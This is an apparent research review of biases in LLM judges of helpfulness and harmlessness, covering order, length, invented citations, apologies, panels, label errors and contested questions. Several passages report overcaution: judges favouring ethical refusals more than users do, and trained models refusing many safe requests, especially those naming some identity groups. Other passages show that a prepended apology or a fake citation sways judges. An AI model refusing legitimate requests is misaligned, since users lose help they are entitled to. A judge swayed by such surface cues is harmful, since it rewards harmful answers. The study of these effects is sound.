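Zhou and colleagues found that language affected judges' verdicts even when perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the judge, was equal. They had suspected that judges favour more predictable text, but the correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Their questions had correct answers, so the study shows that language can outweigh correctness but doesn't measure its effect on judgements of helpfulness.

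### Whether a warning in the prompt helps

Ye and colleagues recommend adding protective phrases to the prompt, and Soumik suggests telling judges to disregard formatting if researchers cannot standardise it. Neither study reports testing such instructions. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested specific warnings, with 500 items for each feature. The standard prompt already contained a general request to avoid bias. The length warning added, among other things, that "a longer answer with more steps is NOT necessarily more correct".

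The table gives results before and after each warning. The figures for order are the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders, and the other figures are the share of correct verdicts.

| Warning about | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0% → 95.2% | 95.0% → 94.4% | 76.4% → 75.4% |
| Formatting | 97.6% → 96.8% | 95.2% → 94.6% | 91.2% → 90.8% |
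| Order | 87.4% → 85.6% | 80.0% → 83.9% | 83.7% → 86.4% |
| Confident tone | 99.0% → 99.0% | 92.4% → 96.0% | 92.8% → 96.4% |
| Invented authority | 78.8% → 90.6% | 71.2% → 82.8% | 51.0% → 74.8% |

The length warning changed accuracy by at most six items in 500, and the formatting warning made all three judges very slightly worse. Both tests used mathematics problems, and the researchers measured accuracy only on the altered answers. Some errors may therefore have come from missing a mistake in the working, which a warning about length cannot fix.

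Warning the model about answer order had mixed results. The prompt with the warning also added criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which the published standard prompt lacks, so the warning itself may not have caused the changes.

The warning about authority helped all three judges a great deal. In one item, a false answer cited a made-up 2021 paper to claim that phones die if charged past 100%, while the correct answer cited no source. But the wrong answer had the invented citation in every pair, so a judge that responded to the warning by rejecting any answer with a citation would have scored perfectly. The same judge would mark down good answers with real sources. A fair test would also include pairs in which the better answer has the citation.

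Asking the judge to reconsider its verdict worked better for length. Yin and colleagues had the judge analyze in writing whether length had influenced its choice, then decide again. Accuracy rose from 76.4% to 91.6% for Gemma and from 94.0% to 98.6% for Claude. When they asked Claude only about "any systematic bias", its accuracy was 94.8%, so most of Claude's gain depended on naming length. The method needs two more calls for each verdict.

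When an answer relied on invented authority, asking the judge to review its verdict helped less than the warning did. In one case the judge recognised that the cited research on vaccines and autism was fraudulent, but it concluded that it had chosen the answer for its relevance and kept the wrong verdict.

These results mostly concern questions with one correct answer. When a judge compares two acceptable replies for helpfulness, it has no single correct answer to check them against, and a warning about length might have a larger or smaller effect than it did here. A developer can test this by padding some of the answers and running the judge with and without the warning.

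### Apologies in safety comparisons

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested how features such as an apology affect judgments of which answer is safer. They used 11 judges and 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, abuse and similar subjects. To test the effect of apologies, they put a sentence such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" in front of an answer and left the rest unchanged. In one example, the apology came before a set of tweets claiming that chemtrails are real.

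The researchers ran two experiments. In the first, each judge compared an original answer with an altered copy and could call a tie. The score is the percentage of wins for the altered copy minus the percentage for the original. In the second, the judge compared answers from two assistants. The researchers altered all the answers from one assistant and measured how much that assistant's win rate changed. For order, a positive figure means the judge favoured the first answer, and a negative figure means it favoured the second.

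| Judge | Apology, same answer | Wordier, same answer | Apology, win rate | Wordier, win rate | Order, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | −25 | +15 | −1 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | −14 | +13 | −1 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | −12 | +10 | −1 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +8 | +6 | 0 | +18 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | −5 | +4 | 0 | −16 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +13 |
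| Command R | −49 | +8 | −8 | −1 | 0 |

When two answers contained the same harmful material but one opened with an apology, GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic one safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that judges associate apologies with safety because models usually apologise when they refuse a dangerous request. The user still receives the harmful material, even if the apology arguably signals disapproval.

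Wordier phrasing had little effect on win rates, and most judges slightly preferred the less wordy answer when the meaning was the same. The prompt may be part of the reason, because one of its two worked examples shows an answer beside a wordier version and gives "Tie" as the correct verdict. The prompt has no example with an apology. A developer could add one, but nobody has tested whether it would work.

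False sources made an answer slightly less likely to win in these safety comparisons, but misled judges into choosing wrong answers on Yin and colleagues' factual questions. A feature's effect seems to depend partly on the criterion for comparing answers.

A judge's agreement with humans was a poor predictor of how well it resisted the influence of apologies. Command R Plus was the least affected by them, but it matched the human verdict on only 62% of pairs, the joint lowest figure, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may react differently.

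### Panels of judges

A panel combines the votes of several judge models, which should help if their errors differ. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried a panel of larger models, a panel of smaller models, and a panel of three judges chosen partly for their opposite biases. In the third panel, Claude 3 Sonnet favoured the second answer, Llama 3 70B favoured the first by about the same amount, and most of the altered features had little effect on Command R Plus.

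The chosen panel was much less sensitive than most individual judges, but apologies and order still affected it. Apologies probably remained a problem because two of the panel's three members strongly favoured them (see the table above), and in a majority vote two judges with the same bias outvote the third. The researchers also chose the members using results from the same pairs, so the panel might do less well on new ones. All three panels matched people on 70% or 71% of pairs, about the same as the best single judge.

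Running one model several times helps even less. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

Yang and colleagues found that repeated votes from one MiniMax model had an error correlation of about 0.7. In the statistical model they fitted to such votes, this correlation reduces the majority's accuracy from 78.4% to about 70.4%, almost the same as a single vote. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose errors were even more correlated, using five votes instead of one raised accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of models from different companies also gained less than they would have if their errors were independent.

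### Similar answers and training data

Irrelevant features have the most influence when little else separates two answers. In a simple model, the probability that the judge chooses A is σ(d + b), where d is the judge's estimate of the difference in quality and b is the effect of an irrelevant feature. With b = 0.8, the feature raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.69 when the answers seem equally good, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 when A is clearly better (d = 3). Errors due to order, length, formatting and apologies should therefore all grow as answers become more alike. Identical texts are an exception, because many judges detect the match and declare a tie.

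Ye and colleagues' repeat runs are evidence of this effect. Given the same prompt again, judges repeated at least 97.0% of their verdicts on factual questions but at most 92.5% on preference data, where the two answers are usually closer in quality. Feng and colleagues' most consistent judge likewise contradicted itself more often when the answers were similar. Ye and colleagues thought the stronger bias they found on preference data showed this effect, but that is weaker evidence, because they tested length and tone on the factual questions and order and citations on the preference data.

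A judge model may detect little difference between two answers even when the real difference is large. In the authority test, one answer was true and the other false, but without a warning Gemma chose the true one only 51.0% of the time. A model that lacks the relevant fact may have little besides style on which to base its choice.

The two answers in a training pair often come from the same assistant, so they are often similar. If their order is random, errors due to order make the labels noisier but do limited damage, because a reward model scores each answer separately, without information about which came first. Length, formatting and apologies are part of the text, so the reward model can learn to reward them.

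Suppose a set of harmlessness labels includes 300 pairs of equally safe answers in which only one answer opens with an apology. If the judge chooses the apologetic answer in 240 of them, the reward model can reduce its loss on these pairs by scoring an apology

ln(240 / 60) ≈ 1.4

points higher. The assistant would then learn to apologise before safe answers too.

A developer with some human labels can correct for such features afterwards. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a statistical model that predicts the correct label from the judge's order-averaged preference and the differences in word count and markdown. But correcting for a bias that isn't there can make the results worse. In the paper's simulation of an unbiased judge, a ranking method that allowed for bias found 79% of the best items, compared with 86% for one that did not.

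## When the two values conflict or people disagree

When one answer is both more helpful and less harmful, an overall verdict should favour it whatever weight the judge gives to each value. When the more helpful answer is also more harmful, the verdict depends on those weights, and a researcher who sees only the verdict learns little about either answer.

Suppose a judge compares the painkiller answers on each criterion separately. It prefers A, which gives the dose with warnings, for helpfulness with probability 0.8 and for harmlessness with probability 0.3. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, A's combined score is

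0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.5w.

B's score is 1 minus A's score, so A wins only if w is above 0.4. Two judges with these probabilities but weights of 0.35 and 0.45 would give A scores of 0.475 and 0.525, so they would choose different answers even though they agree about how helpful and how harmless each one is. If the harmlessness probability were 0.7 instead of 0.3, A would win at any weight.

The choice between A and B can also depend on how the developer combines the verdicts. A developer who trains a separate reward model for each criterion adds scores instead of probabilities, and differences in those scores correspond to log-odds. For the painkiller pair, the log-odds are ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39 and ln(0.3 / 0.7) ≈ −0.85, so A wins if w is above 0.38, almost the same threshold as with probabilities. But if the judge preferred A for helpfulness with probability 0.99, the threshold would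 be 0.29 with probabilities and 0.16 with log-odds. A weight of 0.2 would then favour B with probabilities and A with log-odds.

If an overall prompt doesn't say which value takes priority, the judge has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. Feng and colleagues reproduce the Arena Hard Auto prompt, which asks which assistant's answer is better and tells the judge to consider whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise. It defines a helpful answer as one that "correctly responds to the prompt or follows the instructions". Read literally, this definition favours A. A judge with safety training may still give some weight to harm, and its verdicts on refusals can show whether it does.

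### Refusals on ethical grounds

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, compared the verdicts of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B with users' votes on 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena conversations with a single request. Both models judged the pairs using the prompt format of Zheng and colleagues, which allows ties. A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled answers sorted the answers by type with 88% accuracy. The types included ethical refusals, which cite a concern such as harm or legality, and technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as a lack of current data.

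Each cell gives the percentage of wins, losses and ties.

| Type of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |
| Technical refusal | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |

Ethical refusals won almost four times as often with GPT-4o as with users but lost about equally often with both, so the extra wins correspond to fewer ties. Both GPT-4o and Llama called far fewer ties than users did on every type of answer, which generally raises win rates. Counting a tie as half a win removes this effect and shrinks the gap between GPT-4o and users on ethical refusals from 23 points to 12. Ethical refusals then score 28.5% with users, 40.5% with GPT-4o and 34.5% with Llama, and technical refusals score 35.5%, 34% and 28.5% respectively. Users therefore rated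 ethical refusals lower than technical ones, while both models rated them higher.

Pasch also adjusted for the answer's length, its similarity to the request and the type of answer it competed against. After this adjustment, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. A technical refusal lowered it by 20, 20 and 29 points respectively. The judges did not favour refusals in general, and even ethical refusals lost more often than they won.

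### Wrong verdicts or a different criterion

Zheng and colleagues' prompt does not mention harm, so a judge that rewards a refusal for being safe is using a criterion outside its instructions. Users' votes are not a neutral measure of safety either, because a user who asks for help with a threatening message wants that help, and the person who would be threatened has no vote. Pasch does not say whether users or judges are right. He notes that refusals can protect minors and meet legal duties, but warns that training on verdicts that favor refusals could make assistants more restrictive than their users want.

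Settling the question requires knowing which requests deserved a refusal. Pasch's categories record the reason an answer gives, so a refusal to help build a bomb counts the same as a refusal to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. Favouring the bomb refusal may be correct under a harmlessness criterion, but favouring the other refusal over a useful answer is a mistake under either criterion. A researcher could have people sort the requests by whether they deserved a refusal, then compare judges with users in each group.

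Pasch suspects that safety training causes the difference, but he did not test this. The preference for apologetic wording described earlier may contribute, although technical refusals often contain apologies too.

Judges seem to recognise refusals more reliably than harm. *Blind Refusal* (2026), which examines requests to get around unjust or absurd rules, compared a judge with two human reviewers on 200 items. The judge's kappa with the reviewers was 0.89 and 0.93 on whether an answer helped, deflected or refused, but only 0.56 and 0.50 on harm, because the judge found harm more often than they did. When the judge found no harm, the reviewers' consensus always agreed. A developer who used this judge as a safety filter would discard some acceptable answers but let few harmful ones through, at least on similar requests.

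The wording of a refusal also matters. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that users in earlier studies generally preferred refusals that included explanations and alternatives over bare denials. Answer B, which refers the user to a pharmacist, should therefore do better than "I can't help with that". In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), however, most of the models studied justified their refusals on ethical grounds, which shifts the blame onto the user.

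A judge that sees one answer at a time cannot detect some of the harm from refusals. Even a careful judge cannot tell from one polite refusal that an assistant refuses requests about one nationality more often than another, so a researcher has to count refusals across groups. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) had language models judge single answers for bias. A Mistral model flagged at most 2% of refusals as biased and a Llama model flagged 9% to 14%, while two Gemma models flagged most answers, whether or not they were refusals.

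### Errors in the human labels

Researchers often measure judges against the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected from crowdworkers in their work on training a helpful and harmless assistant. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the harmlessness part of these data. They read 4,200 conversations, a tenth of those that workers had preferred as less harmful, and sorted them into three groups:

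- Acceptable (11.8%): the assistant refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful and gives advice.
- Unhelpful (44.5%): the assistant fails to perform, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question.
- Harmful (43.7%): the assistant answers the dangerous request or expresses harmful opinions, and the other option was worse.

A worker who chose the milder of two harmful answers followed the instructions, and a judge should make the same choice, so these figures are not error rates. Most of the audited pairs test whether a judge can rank two harmful answers or will accept a useless answer as harmless, so that is mostly what agreement with these labels measures. Only about one in eight pairs has a good refusal as the preferred answer, and those pairs are closer to the choices a current assistant presents.

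The audit has limits too. The researchers labelled the conversations themselves, and only one person labelled each. Their categories have no obvious place for a normal answer to a harmless question, although some workers asked such questions, such as what the assistant would write with alphabet soup.

Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three older models on the data. GPT-2 trained on the helpfulness comparisons alone refused about 0.1% of both safe and unsafe requests. When trained on the full data, it refused 61% of unsafe requests but also 34% of safe ones. It refused 92% of safe requests that contained the term "African American" and 20% of those that contained "older". The researchers detected refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the replies they counted may have been confused rather than refusals. They link the differences between groups to the data, where some identity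 terms appear mainly in the harmlessness part.

Real errors in the labels distort a judge's measured agreement. Suppose the judge picks the right answer with probability a, the label is right with probability c, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so measured agreement is

ac + (1 − a)(1 − c) = 0.5 + 2(a − 0.5)(c − 0.5).

If 80% of the labels are right, a judge that is right 90% of the time agrees with them only 74% of the time, and a perfect judge agrees 80% of the time. The best harmlessness prompt of Lee and colleagues had 72.1% agreement, which under the same assumptions would mean it was right about 87% of the time. The actual share of correct labels is unknown, so 87% is only an illustration.

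Independent errors in the labels lower every judge's score but don't change how the judges rank, as long as more than half the labels are right. Errors that a judge shares with the labels can reverse the ranking. A judge that copied every mistake in the labels would score 100% while being right only 80% of the time, and would beat the more accurate judge that scored 74%. Shared errors could arise if workers and judge both prefer longer answers, or if models help to produce the labels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that their accuracy labels came partly from a consensus of judges, so a mistake that most judges make could count as correct.

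### Questions without a consensus

Some disagreement would remain even if every rater were careful. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* gives two reasons why an instruction may have no single correct response. An instruction is ambiguous if it lacks the context needed to infer what the speaker intends, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept. The painkiller comparison is both. The request does not show whether the user has liver disease, and it is unclear whether a sleepless night in pain counts as harm when raters judge which answer is "less harmful". A better definition of harm can fix the vagueness but cannot supply the missing context.

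*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions where people disagree. Its benchmark combines ten datasets on subjects such as moral dilemmas, politics, social norms and unsolved scientific questions. One question is whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. For several datasets that record people's answers, the benchmark includes only questions where at most 70% chose the same answer.

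Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, first answered the questions themselves and could reply "debatable" or something similar. Each model then wrote an answer of up to 100 words for each side, and another copy of the same model judged the two answers. The judge could declare a tie in pairwise comparisons or give both answers the same score in single-answer ratings. The researchers swapped the order of the sides in half the cases and repeated each judgement three times.

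All the models were less neutral when they compared answers than when they answered the questions. When they rated answers, they were less neutral on political and subjective questions but more neutral on a task about ambiguous language. A model that calls a question debatable may therefore still pick a side when it labels training data on that question.

However, a judge's choice of answer does not always reflect an opinion on the question. Under Zheng and colleagues' prompts, which the researchers also used here, judges assess helpfulness, accuracy and depth, so one side may win because its answer is better written. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges gave more weight to reasoning and presentation than to the side taken. When they gave GPT-4o one-word answers instead, it scored both very low because it had little to assess.

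Two other findings are stronger evidence that the judges had preferences of their own. When models debated a question before a judge model, the proportion of ties depended mainly on the judge and hardly on the debaters. On questions with recorded human answers, the judges that chose most consistently matched the spread of human opinion least well. If people split 55 to 45, for example, a judge that always chooses the majority's side doesn't reflect the 45% who disagree.

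Radharapu and colleagues do not think models should be neutral on every disputed question. Laws on alcohol differ between countries, for example, and a developer may want an assistant to take a definite position in each. They also note that people may disagree about whether a question is open at all, such as whether Adam and Eve were real people.

### Validation when several verdicts are defensible

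Most studies ask raters for a single option, so a rater who finds both answers defensible has to pick one. People and judges may pick differently, and a judge may then be marked wrong for a defensible verdict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, proposed asking raters to select every option they consider reasonable, which they call a response set.

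An invented example shows how this can mislead a developer. People find both answers defensible in 40 of 100 pairs. When they have to name one, they pick the more informative answer 80% of the time. Judge 1 also finds both defensible in these pairs, but picks the more cautious answer 80% of the time. It matches a person on

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

of them. Judge 2 considers only the informative answer defensible, always picks it, and matches a person on 80%. If both judges match people on the other 60 pairs, Judge 1 scores about 73% and Judge 2 scores 92%. With response sets, Judge 1 would match people on all 100 pairs and Judge 2 on only 60.

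In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that this effect could harm the choice of judge more than careless ratings did, even when raters made errors 30% of the time. Their explanation is that careless ratings affect only the human side of every comparison, while judges differ in how they choose between defensible options. Decisions based on one rating per item also differed from those of the whole simulated population on 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tested.

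Simulations depend on assumptions about how raters behave, but the final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), tested the method on real ratings, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

### Comparing the remedies

Separate verdicts keep the most information, and workers in Dai and colleagues' study agreed with each other more often when asked the two questions separately. For the painkiller pair, a developer who stores 0.8 and 0.3 can later change how the two are weighted without running the judge again. But training an assistant requires one score for each answer, so the developer must still choose how to combine the two.

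A stated priority makes that choice visible. It can be a weight, or a rule that rejects harmful answers and then picks the more helpful of the rest. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) contains a prompt that would suit the first step of such a rule. The judge reads one answer and replies yes or no to whether it is harmful. The criteria include whether the answer gives "sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care". Both painkiller answers should pass. But if the judge marks A as harmful 15% of the time and never marks B, the rule selects A with probability 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, compared with 0.55 when the two values have equal weight.

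The rule ignores any risk too small for the judge to label harmful. This works better for an ordinary question about back pain than for a request where a small risk of death matters. The rule can also go wrong when the judge labels answers harmful too readily, as the judge in *Blind Refusal* does.

Allowing ties helps when two answers are about equally good, but it helps less when the values conflict. A tie gets the same label of 0.5 whether the answers are two identical refusals or a useful, slightly risky answer and a cautious one. Allowing ties may also make little difference in practice, since GPT-4o returned a tie on only 9% of ordinary answers in Pasch's data. A prompt could offer a separate verdict for "depends on the priority between helpfulness and harmlessness", and a developer could send those comparisons to people for review. None of these studies tested such an option.

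Recording the spread of human opinion is the only one of the four remedies that shows how divided people are, and it costs the most. If 6 of 10 people prefer A, the standard error of that share is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10) ≈ 0.15,

so the result is compatible with a clear majority for either answer. With 100 people, the standard error falls to about 0.05. A developer could afford that for a few hundred disputed pairs used to validate a judge, but hardly for 100,000 training pairs. The judge's own probabilities are a poor substitute, because a judge can be nearly certain about a pair that divides people almost evenly. The average also hides who disagrees. If nurses mostly prefer B and people with chronic pain mostly prefer A, a label of 0.6 depends on how many of each the developer asked.
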